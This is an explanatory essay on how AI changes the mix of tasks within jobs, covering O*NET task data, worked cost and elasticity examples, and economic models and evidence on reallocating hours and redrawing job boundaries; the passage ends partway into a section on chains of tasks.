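# How jobs change their mix of tasks when AI makes some work cheaper, and how to measure it

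## Jobs, tasks and the cost of doing them

The task approach is a way of studying work in which researchers treat a job as a collection of separate tasks and examine how a new technology affects each one. Labour economists developed it in the early 2000s to explain the effects of computers, and many researchers now use it to study artificial intelligence. It is based on the observation that a technology seldom does everything a worker does. It makes some tasks cheaper, and the employer and the worker then have to decide what the job will consist of.

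Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, code or images on request, has put many jobs in this position. In the United States, 26% of workers reported using it at work in late 2024 and 43% by early 2026, according to survey figures in *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), a study of 35 European countries. Henseke writes that, on the task approach, the mix of tasks within a job should adjust first, as AI takes over some tasks, creates others, and frees time for the rest. He regards this prediction as largely untested in European workplaces. Testing it requires distinguishing between "job", "occupation" and "task", which are easy to confuse.

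A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as drafting a contract or counting cash. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, separates tasks from skills, which are a worker's capabilities for performing tasks. Skills produce nothing until the worker applies them to a task, and the worker can apply the same skills to different tasks when prices or machines change. A job is the set of tasks that one employer assigns to one worker. An occupation is a category of similar jobs in an official classification, such as bank teller or paralegal. A job's task bundle is its tasks and the hours spent on each. A task's share is the fraction of the worker's hours spent on it. Someone who drafts documents for 16 hours of a 40-hour week has a drafting share of 40%.

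### How O*NET describes an occupation

Official statistics mostly record occupations. To find out which tasks an occupation involves, researchers usually use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. After the August 2026 release, it held data from job holders and occupational experts on 912 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

Paralegals, who help lawyers by investigating facts and preparing documents, are a convenient example. O*NET's entry for *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* has 14 task statements, including "File pleadings with court clerks" and others about meeting clients, gathering statutes and decisions, and managing attorneys' calendars. The occupation had 376,200 employees in the United States in 2024, with a median wage of $29.33 an hour. They include immigration, litigation and real estate paralegals, who presumably spend their weeks rather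 differently.

O*NET's *Task Statements* contains 18,838 statements, or about 20 per occupation. A statement counts as "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance; the rest are "supplemental". Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so the statements are specific but cannot by themselves show where two occupations overlap.

For that purpose O*NET has a second layer, detailed work activities (DWAs), which several task statements can share. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* contains 24,087 links between the two layers. Each of the 2,087 detailed activities in O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* belongs to one intermediate activity, and each of the 332 intermediate activities in O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs* belongs to one general activity. For example, the paralegal's detailed activity "Research relevant legal materials to aid decision making" belongs to the intermediate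 activity "Consult legal materials or public records", which belongs to the general activity "Getting Information". Preparing legal documents falls under a different general activity, "Documenting/Recording Information".

The detailed activities are short enough to show to workers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed respondents in a national US survey the ten most important activities for their occupation, and asked which ones they regularly performed and which of those they used AI to help with.

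O*NET does not record the hours workers spend on each task. Its *Task Ratings* cover importance, relevance and frequency, and none of these gives a task share. A paralegal may update a calendar every day but spend only five minutes on it, and prepare for trial only twice a year but spend two weeks on it each time. Autor adds that having one description per occupation hides the differences among the people in it. The descriptions also go out of date, so a researcher who relies on them may be studying an earlier version of the job.

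### From jobs to tasks

By the end of the 1990s, economists knew that firms and industries with more computers also employed more college graduates. The standard explanation was that technology favoured skilled workers. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, addressed the criticism that this only labelled the correlation, without explaining what computers do, or what people do with them, that makes educated workers more valuable.

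They looked at work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks, and asked which of these a computer could perform. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people could do it but couldn't spell out the rules. Change in their model comes from the price of computing, which had fallen more than a trillion-fold. As it falls, employers substitute computers for workers in routine tasks, while workers who solve problems and handle complicated communication become more productive because they have more and better information. US data for 1960 to 1998 matched what they expected. From the 1970s, labour moved out of routine tasks and into nonroutine analytic and interactive ones, with the movement concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest.

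The cash machine shows why it helps to ask about tasks instead of jobs. Autor and colleagues remark in a footnote that it took over many of a bank teller's functions, although it could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the money. Because the machine does only part of the teller's job, there is a clear answer to whether it can dispense cash but not to whether it can replace a teller.

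Some of the paper's examples are out of date. It classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine, but machines now do both. Henseke counts language comprehension, writing text and code, and synthesizing information among the tasks that generative AI has made feasible for machines. The boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks has therefore moved a long way since 2003, but the method of considering tasks one at a time does not depend on where that boundary lies.

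The method also changed what economists could conclude about pay. *Tasks at Work* (2026) recounts that earlier models assumed every technology works by making a whole group of workers or machines more productive. In the standard versions, technology that favoured skilled workers always raised the real wages of unskilled workers too, even as it widened the pay gap between the two groups. That result no longer holds once a machine can take over particular tasks from particular people. Autor explains that the displaced workers may crowd into tasks at which they are less productive, so their wages can fall while total output rises.

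### What a task costs

Whether an employer uses a machine for a task depends on cost as well as on what the machine can do. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which relied heavily on robots to build cars in Japan but used far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. The robots were much the same in both countries. In the task approach, a task goes to the worker or machine that can do it at the lowest economic cost, which includes what the worker's time would be worth in another use.

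The cost of doing a task with AI consists of the worker's time on the task, the time spent checking the AI's output, the fee for the AI, and the expected cost of errors.

Cost of a task = hourly cost of the worker × (hours doing + hours checking) + AI fee + (chance of an error × loss from the error)

Suppose a worker who costs an employer $40 an hour drafts a document by hand in two hours, for a total of $80. If an AI system drafts it instead for a $1 fee, the worker might need half an hour to check it ($20), and there might be a 5% chance of an error costing $200 ($10 on average). The draft then costs $31. Its cost has fallen by 61%, and the worker's time on it by 75%. The percentages differ because, in this example, the fee and the errors add to the cost but not to the worker's hours.

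The example deliberately favors AI in one respect by leaving out the time spent on instructions. Henseke lists learning to write effective prompts, evaluating the output and fitting the tool into existing routines among the costs of using AI. The example also assumes that the hand-written draft has no errors, so the 5% is best read as the extra risk that comes with AI. If a worker makes fewer mistakes with AI than without it, the last term becomes a saving.

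The AI draft's $49 advantage would disappear if checking took more than about an hour and 43 minutes, or if the loss from an error rose above $1,180. A wrong clause in a legal document can easily cost a client more than that, so AI may be cheaper for one document but not for another of the same length. The advantage also depends on wages. At $4 an hour, the hand-written draft would cost $8 and the AI draft $13, so the employer would do best to leave the work with the worker, as in the Nissan result.

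### Four ways a job can change

When the cost of one task falls, a job's bundle of tasks can change in four ways. Dropping means the worker stops doing a task, because a machine or another person does it or nobody does. Adding means the worker starts doing a task that is new to the job. Reweighting moves hours between tasks without changing the list. Reshaping keeps the task's name but changes the worker's part in it, for example from writing to checking.

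All four can happen at once. The following 40-hour job is invented, but a paralegal would recognise its original tasks.

| Task | Hours before | Hours after | Difference | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 16 | 8 (now mostly checking) | −8 | Reweighting and reshaping |
| Research | 12 | 10 | −2 | Reweighting |
| Clients | 8 | 14 | +6 | Reweighting |
| Filing | 4 | 0 | −4 | Dropping |
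| Data analysis | 0 | 8 | +8 | Adding |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 0 | |

A simple way to put a number on the change is to add up the differences, ignoring their signs, and divide by two. The halving is necessary because every hour that leaves one task turns up in another, so the plain sum counts it twice. Here the differences come to 28 hours, and half of that is 14 hours, or 35% of the week. If the length of the week changes too, the same calculation works on task shares in place of hours:

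Change in the bundle = ½ × the sum, over all tasks, of |share after − share before|

The result is 0 when no task's share changes and 100% when all of the worker's tasks are new. In the example, 14 hours moved, with 8 going to the added task, data analysis, and 6 to client work. Dropping filing freed only 4 of those hours, and reweighting freed the other 10. A study that asked workers only which tasks they had gained or lost would pick up data analysis and filing but miss the fall in drafting, which freed twice as many hours as filing did.

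The 35% figure does not count changes within drafting. Suppose the paralegal used to write for all 16 drafting hours, and now writes for 2 and spends the other 6 drafting hours checking what the AI has written. If the table listed writing and checking separately, the change would be 20 hours, or 50%. In a more extreme case, the paralegal might still spend 16 hours on drafting, all of it now checking, with no change to other tasks. With drafting as a single entry, the measure would then be zero, although the work had become quite different.

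The number therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the work. Splitting a task into parts can raise the measured change or leave it the same, but cannot lower it, so percentages from two studies with different task lists are not comparable. O*NET is of limited use for separating writing from checking. One of its task statements for paralegals begins "Prepare, edit, or review legal documents", which combines the two, and Bick and colleagues observe that in most occupations editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report.

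Hours are also a poor guide to output. The paralegal in the example spends two hours on a hand-written draft and half an hour on an AI draft. The paralegal now finishes 13 drafts a week, up from 8, even though drafting takes up a smaller share of the job.

### What a job contains and how many people hold it

Technology can change the number of people who hold a job as well as the tasks within it, and the two changes are hard to tell apart in aggregate data. Suppose all 376,200 American paralegals had the job in the table. Before the change, they would spend about 6 million hours a week drafting. If they all moved to the new bundle, the total would fall to about 3 million. It would fall by the same amount if employers dismissed half of the paralegals and the rest worked as before.

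Economists call the first kind of change the intensive margin and the second the extensive margin, and they have tried to divide past changes in work between the two. Employment figures capture only the extensive margin. So does any measure that attaches one fixed O*NET description to each occupation, because it changes only when occupations grow or shrink. Autor thinks it is reasonable to assume that the two margins usually move in the same direction. If they do, such measures understate how much work has changed.

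But they need not move together. Cheaper drafts might bring law firms so much new business that they employed twice as many paralegals, each drafting for half as long. The country's paralegals would still spend 6 million hours a week on drafting, even though each paralegal's job had changed.

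## Moving hours between tasks when one gets cheaper

Suppose an employer gives a worker AI for one task but keeps the list of tasks and the length of the week the same. The worker may spend less time on the faster task and more on the others, as most people would expect, but the hours can also stay where they were or move towards the faster task. The outcome depends on how readily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

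When the elasticity is low, the tasks have to be done in roughly fixed proportions. A paralegal who drafts twice as many documents usually can't make up for skipping the client meetings that the documents depend on. When the elasticity is high, one task can stand in for another. A salesperson who wins customers equally well by email and by phone loses little by writing more emails and making fewer calls.

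### Where the hours go

Take a job with two equally important tasks. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of each task that the worker completes in a week, and let s be the elasticity of substitution. If s is the same whatever the mix of tasks, the job's output is

Output = [½ x₁^((s−1)/s) + ½ x₂^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

When s = 1, the outer exponent, s/(s−1), divides by zero, so the square root of x₁ × x₂ replaces the formula. The amount of each task equals the worker's productivity at it (A) times the hours spent on it (h), so x₁ = A₁h₁ and x₂ = A₂h₂.

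The worker gets the most out of the week when one more hour would add the same amount to output on either task. Otherwise it would pay to move time to the task where an hour adds more. In this formula, an extra hour on a task adds an amount proportional to A^((s−1)/s) × h^(−1/s). Setting the two amounts equal gives

(h₁/h₂)^(1/s) = (A₁/A₂)^((s−1)/s)

Raising both sides to the power s then gives the result:

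h₁/h₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(s−1)

The ratio of hours equals the ratio of productivities raised to the power s − 1. For example, suppose someone works 40 hours a week, 20 on documents and 20 on consultations, and each document or consultation takes an hour. AI then triples the worker's productivity on documents.

| Elasticity (s) | Hours on documents | Share of the week | Documents finished | Consultations held | Rise in the job's output |
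|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 | 25% | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 37% | 44 | 25 | 61% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 60 | 20 | 73% |
| 2 | 30 | 75% | 90 | 10 | 100% |

A task that gets faster can take up more of a worker's time, because the worker may choose to do a lot more of it. Each document now takes a third as long, which on its own would cut the hours spent on documents by two thirds. But the number of documents per consultation also rises, by a factor of 3^s. At s = 2, the worker produces nine documents per consultation instead of one. At a third of the time each, those documents take three times as many hours as the consultations. At s = 0.5, the number of documents per consultation rises by a factor of only 1.7, which is too little to use up the time saved.

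A researcher can't tell where the hours went from the time saved per document alone, because that saving is two-thirds in every row of the table. The measure of change in the task bundle isn't enough either, because it is 25% both when s is close to 0 and when s is 2, although the hours moved in opposite directions.

The formula can also be used to estimate s from observed changes in hours and productivity. Even when tasks are unequal, the change in the ratio of hours equals the change in relative productivity raised to the power s − 1. The invented paralegal went from 8 drafts in 16 hours to 13 drafts in 8 hours, so productivity at drafting rose by a factor of 3.25, while the time spent on everything else grew from 24 hours to 32. If everything else counts as one task whose productivity did not change, s is about 0.17. This estimate is rough because the paralegal also dropped one task and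 added another. To estimate s for a real job, a researcher would also need to know how productivity changed on the other tasks.

Economists who model AI often have to assume a value for this elasticity. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) contrasts an example by Jones and Tonetti, which uses ½, with a model by Davidson and colleagues, which uses 1. He notes that setting it at 1 eliminates bottlenecks by construction. Both values describe whole economies or sectors, so they don't help much in deciding whether a paralegal's drafting can replace client work.

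The derivation also assumes that the worker uses all 40 hours and divides them to produce as much as possible. Workers may instead use some of the saved time to work at a slower pace. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that on-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of working time among users of generative AI. The formula also doesn't determine how many such workers the employer will want, which depends on how much more of the product customers buy when its price falls.

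### When the machine needs no help

In every row of the table, the worker still has to spend some time on each document. If AI can produce documents without help, the hours on documents fall to zero whatever the elasticity, and the worker moves those hours to the remaining tasks. If there are several remaining tasks, the hours on each grow by the same percentage under the formula, because the worker's relative productivity across those tasks has not changed.

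If s is above 1, the hours spent on a task can rise for a long time and then fall to zero. At s = 2, the worker spends 20 hours on documents before AI, 30 when AI triples productivity, about 36 when it raises productivity tenfold, and none when AI works alone. An increase in the time people spend on a task with AI is therefore weak evidence that they will keep doing it.

In practice, the hours may not fall to zero. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper on why tasks come bundled into jobs, workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because doing them makes the workers more productive at related tasks that the machine can't do.

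### When AI improves several tasks by different amounts

Most jobs have more than two tasks, and AI may improve many of them at once. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, model this case and test the model on publicly traded American companies.

Hampole and colleagues also combine a job's tasks with a constant elasticity, but they model AI as software that can do part of a task in the worker's place and gets cheaper over time. In the derivation above, AI makes the worker's hour more productive. In their model, whether hours leave the task depends on whether software replaces labour within a task more readily than one task replaces another. They assume that it does. On that assumption, hours leave a task that AI improves more than the others even if s is 2, because the elasticity between software and labour must then be above 2.

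Their result for hours is approximately

Percentage change in a task's hours = −k × (AI improvement in that task − average improvement across the job)

Here k is a positive number that depends on the two elasticities, on software's share of costs, and on how quickly the returns to extra effort on a single task diminish. A task can gain hours even if AI has improved it, as long as AI has improved the job's other tasks more. If AI improves every task equally, no hours move between tasks.

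The same reasoning applies to how many workers the employer wants. Suppose two jobs have two tasks each. In the first job, AI cuts the cost of software by 10% for both tasks. In the second, it cuts the cost by 20% for one task and leaves the other unchanged. The average cut is 10% in both jobs, but demand for workers falls more in the first, because they have no less affected task to turn to. In the second, workers can move to the unaffected task, which offsets part of the fall. If the cut is large enough and confined to few enough tasks, demand can rise. To capture this effect, Hampole and colleagues measure the concentration of exposure, which is the average squared difference between each task's exposure and the job's average. Sales managers and telemarketers, for example, have similar average exposure to AI that automates customer service, but the managers' exposure is more concentrated,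 so the model implies smaller job losses for them.

To measure exposure, the researchers used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job adverts. Their main analysis covers 2014 to 2023. They looked for employees who described building AI applications for their firms, and used a language model to extract more than a million specific uses. From one JPMorgan Chase employee's profile, for instance, they extracted forecasting risk and fraud in lending. They then compared the wording of each use with about 20,000 O*NET tasks, and counted a task as exposed to a use if their similarity was in the top 5% of all pairs. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have different exposure if their employers use AI for different things.

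Large and profitable firms adopt AI more and also tend to grow more slowly, so simply comparing firms would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that affects a firm's employment only through its use of AI. They used the universities from which each firm hired in 2005–2009, before modern AI spread. State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial firms, for example, but State Street recruited heavily in New England and BNY Mellon in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If more graduates of one firm's usual universities later went into AI work, that firm could adopt AI more cheaply. The researchers predicted which tasks AI would affect from how all other firms used it.

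In the preferred estimate, raising a job's average exposure by one standard deviation reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. Raising concentration by one standard deviation increased that share by about 7.5%. So a job one standard deviation higher than another on both measures would lose roughly 7% of its share relative to the other. AI adoption also made firms grow, which raised employment across occupations. Within firms, employment in jobs near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid jobs, but these jobs were more common at growing firms, and their share of total employment rose slightly.

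The estimated offset from concentration depends heavily on the instrument, and is only 1.3% to 1.9% without it. Hampole and colleagues attribute the gap to measurement error, which is plausible because many firms have only a few recorded uses of AI from which to calculate concentration. A more serious objection is that firms recruiting from prestigious universities may grow for other reasons. To address this, the researchers removed the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, and the results persisted.

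To find out whether the remaining workers changed how they spent their time, Hampole and colleagues used the skills that firms listed in job adverts. A one-standard-deviation rise in a task's exposure reduced the share of listed skills related to that task by about 2% over five years, compared with other tasks in the same job. The direction fits the prediction, but the share of skills listed in adverts is only a rough proxy for hours. In the first version of the paper, in February 2025, they estimated a 4.5% fall, using a different instrument based on the other companies from which each firm hired. Their employment estimates, −14% and +8% in that version, barely changed in the revision. The data end in 2023, so they mostly concern older forms of machine learning, not generative AI.

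### Who gains when the remaining tasks take over the week

Workers in the same job may be good at different parts of it. Hampole and colleagues leave out this possibility, but it is central to the model in Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2026). In that model, workers have a separate skill level for each task and choose an occupation partly based on those skills. They must then do all of the occupation's tasks that machines don't do, including those they do badly.

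Freund and Mann use an elasticity of 1 between the tasks in a job. A task's share of the worker's hours then equals its weight in the occupation divided by the total weight of the tasks people still do. So making a worker faster at a task doesn't move hours between tasks, as in the third row of the table above. Hours move only when a machine takes over some or all of a task.

In their example, workers in an occupation spend 20% of their time on a task that AI then takes over, and 40%, 10% and 30% on three others. The three remaining tasks then take 50%, 12.5% and 37.5% of their time. In a 40-hour week, the 8 freed hours are divided among these tasks in proportion to the time each already took, so the largest gets 4 more hours. If AI could do only half of the first task, workers would still spend about 11% of the week on it, and about 44%, 11% and 33% on the others.

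The new mix of tasks changes wages as follows, before any gains or losses that affect everyone in the occupation:

Wage effect = automated task's share × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

If the automated task had a 20% share, a worker who is 30% more productive at the remaining tasks than at that one gains about 6% (0.2 × 30%). A colleague with the opposite strengths loses about 6%. Both have the same exposure to AI and the same change in their timesheets.

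To project these effects for real workers, Freund and Mann need to know people's skills at individual tasks, which no survey records. They infer these skills from the jobs people chose and what they earned. The August 2025 version of their paper gives an example. Economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has worked as both, their wage as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their wage as an economist then indicates how well they write. If someone has worked only as an economist, they probably don't code well enough for engineering to have been the better choice.

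The estimates use data on 6,033 Americans whose careers the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth followed from 1979 to 2018. Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET statements into 38 kinds of task, then used a language model to generate time diaries showing how long workers in each occupation spend on each kind. They checked the results against O*NET's importance ratings and a German survey of workers. Because a language model estimated the time shares, they can't serve as evidence of how workers' hours have changed. Across occupations, employment in Freund and Mann's economic model has a correlation of 0.94 with actual employment, but the correlation for average wages is only 0.49.

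For the AI projection, Freund and Mann assume that AI takes over a fraction of each kind of task, equal to the share of its O*NET statements that an earlier study rated as fully automatable. Most of the affected work is information processing. In the model, wages rise on average in moderately exposed occupations, because workers can concentrate on what they do best, and fall in highly exposed ones, where AI takes over the work that people had chosen the occupation for. Social and skilled manual abilities become more valuable, and analytical abilities become less valuable. Low earners gain somewhat more than high earners, but average changes across the wage distribution are all between about −1% and +3%. Individual gains and losses are much larger. When Freund and Mann hold the task mix fixed, the pattern of gains at moderate exposure and losses at high exposure disappears.

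These projections are still changing. In the 2025 version, workers who were best at information processing left the exposed office jobs and took large losses, while the people who moved into those jobs gained the most. In the 2026 version, the people who stay have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Those who stay and lose are "trapped" because the other occupations they would probably choose have also become worse for them. In both versions, people tend to lose if they are relatively good at the automated work and gain if they are relatively good at the rest.

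*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about the finding on low earners. In its model, the effect on inequality depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and on how capable the technology is compared with the workers. In many of the cases studied, inequality first falls as the technology improves and then rises. So a projection based on AI at one level of capability may not hold once AI improves.

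### When every task affects the value of the others

An error in one part of a job can ruin the rest. For example, a well-argued court filing is worth little if it arrives after the deadline. Economists represent such work by multiplying the quality of the tasks together. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* traces this approach to Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

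In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this idea to the tasks within a job. When a machine does one task at a given quality, the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the remaining tasks. With more time for each, the worker does them better, and because the qualities multiply, the improvement raises the value of the other tasks. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose someone works 30 hours a week, 10 on each of three tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, with 10 hours giving a quality of 1, and the job's output is the product of the three qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Now a free machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.6. The worker spends 15 hours on each of the other two, which raises their quality to 1.5. Output becomes 0.6 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the employer gets 35% more output even though the machine does its task worse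 than the worker did.

In this case, automating one task is worthwhile once the machine's quality passes 0.44. Automating a second is worthwhile only above 0.75, and the worker should keep the last task until the machine's quality reaches 3, because the worker can now spend all 30 hours on it. These thresholds illustrate two of Gans and Goldfarb's results. Automating one task changes the return to automating others, so an employer can't judge each task separately. Hours also move in jumps even when the machine improves smoothly. The worker's time on the first automated task drops from 10 hours to zero when quality passes 0.44. In the general model, employers may even need to automate several tasks together for any automation to be worthwhile.

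Their third result is that labour income can rise when AI automates part of a job, because the remaining tasks become bottlenecks and good work on them is worth more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure indices, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace. The argument is theoretical, and how far it applies depends on how often poor work on one task spoils the others. That seems likely for court filings and less likely for the work of a shop assistant who stocks shelves and serves customers.

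### What timesheets could settle

In all the models, a worker stops spending time on a task once a machine has taken over all of it. The models differ on tasks that the worker still does with AI's help. Suppose AI makes a paralegal three times as fast at drafting but can't draft alone. Freund and Mann's formula leaves the drafting hours unchanged. In Hampole and colleagues' model, the paralegal would spend fewer hours drafting if AI did part of the work and improved drafting more than the paralegal's other tasks. Recording hours before and after the paralegal starts using AI could distinguish these predictions, provided the record also showed which parts of drafting the paralegal still did.

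Freund and Mann's assumption also implies that, even without AI, people in the same job divide their time in the same way, however good they are at each task. If the elasticity were 0.5, someone twice as fast as a colleague at one of two equal tasks would spend about 41% of the week on it instead of 50%. Comparing how fast and slow workers divide their time could therefore help to estimate the elasticity, although employers may give more of a task to the people who are best at it.

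The two papers also differ on timing. In Hampole and colleagues' paper, hours gradually move away from a task as the software gets cheaper. In Gans and Goldfarb's, hours may stay the same while AI improves, then fall to zero when the employer decides to automate. A study that ended shortly before that decision would find no effect, but that wouldn't mean none was coming.

Hampole and colleagues' estimates partly support Gans and Goldfarb's criticism of exposure indices. A forecast based only on average exposure would miss the offset from concentration, which is about half as large as the direct loss. But Hampole and colleagues hold that the average and the concentration together are enough to predict the relative effect on employment within a firm. If Gans and Goldfarb are right, a forecast also needs to account for which tasks the employer has already automated, because the effect of automating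 another task depends on them.

Any such test is harder if employers also change which tasks belong to the job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that estimates based on exposure can then be biased in either direction, and that finding the direction requires data on which tasks employers added to or removed from jobs.

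## Redrawing the boundaries between jobs

Employers decide which tasks belong to a job as well as how long workers spend on each. A company might have its marketers analyse their own sales data, for example, or give the analysis to a specialist. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report from OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, traces economists' main ideas about this choice to two papers. Rosen (1978) explained the division of labour by how well different kinds of worker can substitute for one another. Becker and Murphy (1992) showed that employers must weigh the gains from specialising against the cost of coordinating the specialists.

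Specialists are faster at their own work, but passing work between people takes time and causes mistakes. An analyst has to find out what a marketer wants, and the marketer has to understand what the analyst did. These delays and mistakes limit how finely an employer can divide the work.

### When a handover is worth the time

Suppose a marketer needs an analysis of last month's sales. Using a specialist analyst would take 8 hours, including 2 for the handover, while the marketer would take 10 hours alone. If both cost the employer the same per hour, it is cheaper to split the work. AI then cuts the time to 5 hours with the analyst, still including 2 for the handover, and to 4 hours for the marketer alone. Now it is cheaper for the marketer to do everything, so the jobs merge.

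The employer should split the work when

Specialist's hours + handover hours < generalist's hours

Handing work to a specialist is worthwhile only if the handover takes less time than the specialist saves. The handover still takes 2 hours, so it was worthwhile when the analyst saved 4 hours but isn't now that the analyst saves only 1.

AI helped the marketer more than the analyst in this example, but the jobs could have merged even if it had helped both equally. If AI had made both of them three times as fast, the analyst would take 2 hours and the marketer 3 hours and 20 minutes. Using the analyst would save only 80 minutes, which is less than the handover takes. If AI had also made the handover three times as fast, splitting the work would still have taken less time.

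AI can also split a job. In the table, handovers at Company B take 5 hours because its sales data are hard to explain to an outsider.

| Situation | Analyst's hours | Handover | Total if split | Marketer alone | Cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, before AI | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 | Split |
| Company A, with AI | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Merged |
| Company B, before AI | 6 | 5 | 11 | 10 | Merged |
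| Company B, if AI shortens the handover | 6 | 1 | 7 | 10 | Split |
| Company B, if AI mostly helps the analyst | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | Split |

Wages can change these answers. With AI, Company A's work takes 4 hours if the marketer does it all, or 5 hours if it is split. If the marketer's time costs over 25% more than the analyst's, and the handover takes only the analyst's time, the company should keep the work split.

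When Company A merges the work, the marketer gains a task and the analyst loses one. A survey of marketers would record a broader job but miss any analyst who no longer had one. One technology can also have both effects in the same firm, as digital cheque images did at the American bank that researchers call Cabot Bank.

Handing a task to a machine may avoid the work of coordination altogether. *Automation Enables Specialization* studies supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and collect payment. It reports that when cashiers scanned faster, they took longer over payments, so effort on one task made the other harder. The researchers rotated cashiers between this job and a redesigned version of it. The results supported the idea that workers put more effort into their remaining tasks when a machine takes one over.

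### Moving a boundary without automating anything

Gans builds the same trade-off into a model of a whole labour market. He orders tasks from least to most expert, and employers divide this range into jobs. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who adds easy tasks to an expert's job pays the expert's rate for them. Dividing the range into more jobs avoids this, but each worker who receives work then has to reconstruct what the previous worker did. Employers choose the division that balances the extra wages against the cost of this reconstruction.

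AI can therefore move the boundaries between jobs just by reducing this loss of context, even if people still do every task themselves. For example, it might summarise a case file for the next person who works on it. The fourth row of the table is a case of this kind. A measure of exposure could easily miss it, because the handover may not appear on either job's list of tasks.

If a machine takes over a task inside a job, the effect depends on how the machine connects to the rest of the work. Gans finds that the job splits if the machine takes in and returns work in a fixed form. If running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context, a job in the middle of the range of expertise widens, provided the number of jobs stays the same. A paralegal's job might split around a court's electronic filing system, but widen around a drafting tool that needs someone who knows the client's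 case.

In Gans's model, automating a task can eliminate the less expert job that used to include it, while the need for context preserves the most expert job. For instance, if an attorney used AI for research that a paralegal used to do, the paralegal's job could disappear, but the attorney would still be needed for their knowledge of the case.

Gans also shows that the content of jobs can change a lot while costs barely fall. The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so an employer loses little when the boundary between two jobs is slightly away from the cheapest position. Suppose a junior does 40% of the work on a product and a senior does the rest, and a new technology makes 50% the cheapest share for the junior. The product costs $100 at the cheapest boundary, and being away from it by a fraction d of the work adds $200 × d². Keeping the junior's share at 40% would add $200 × 0.1²,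 or $2, so the employer moves a tenth of the work to save about 2% of the cost. If the cheapest share had risen only to 45%, half as much work would move, and the saving would be 50 cents.

The $2 is only the gain from moving the boundary, and the technology may save much more. Still, a researcher looking for reorganised jobs in productivity figures could easily miss them, and an employer could put off reorganising for years at little cost. The result applies to smooth changes that leave the number of jobs the same. In the model, reorganisations are sudden when interfaces are standardised or the number of jobs changes.

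### Jobs that are hard to take apart

A machine can do a task well and still be of little use on its own if the task is hard to separate from the rest of the job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can assist the worker with one of them, or do it alone while the worker does the other. Employers pay for whole jobs, so AI's effect depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks.

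The tasks in a weak bundle can be separated with little loss, so when AI takes over one, the job narrows to the rest. Suppose 100 people in a support team spend half their time on routine queries and half on difficult ones, and every customer has some of each. If AI answers all the routine queries, the same people can serve twice as many customers. If lower prices bring in 30% more customers, the company needs only 65 people. It would need more than 100 only if the number of customers more than doubled. Garicano and colleagues find that AI substitutes for workers in weak bundles when demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that a lower price brings in few extra sales.

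In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance, but the worker keeps both tasks. If the support team had to stay involved in routine queries, and AI only halved the time these took, each customer would need 75% as much work as before. With 20% more customers, the company would need 90 people. So a strong bundle protects jobs in this example, though some are still lost. Garicano and colleagues find that it also protects the workers' share of the revenue.

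Radiologists are the standard example of a strong bundle. Their tasks include talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases, according to notes on a talk published by Princeton. The notes also mention a 2016 warning by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would displace radiologists. They give three reasons why tasks may stay together: people may need to synchronise their actions, what they learn from one task may help with another, or the employer may be able to measure only the combined result. For example, a surgeon's questions may help a radiologist interpret a scan. If the treatment then goes badly, it may be hard to tell whether the reading or the conversation was the cause.

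To use bundle strength for prediction, a researcher would have to measure the cost of separating a job's tasks before AI arrived, rather than infer it afterward from the fact that people kept the job. Existing arrangements provide some evidence. At night, many hospitals send scans to radiologists working elsewhere, which suggests that reading scans is easier to separate from the rest of the job than the example implies.

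### Chains of tasks that AI does together

The models so far mostly leave out the order of the work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that this order affects which tasks AI takes over. They divide production into steps that must be done in order. A data scientist, for example, might define a business question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present it. AI could do the middle three steps in one go, with the data scientist checking only the draft. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain.

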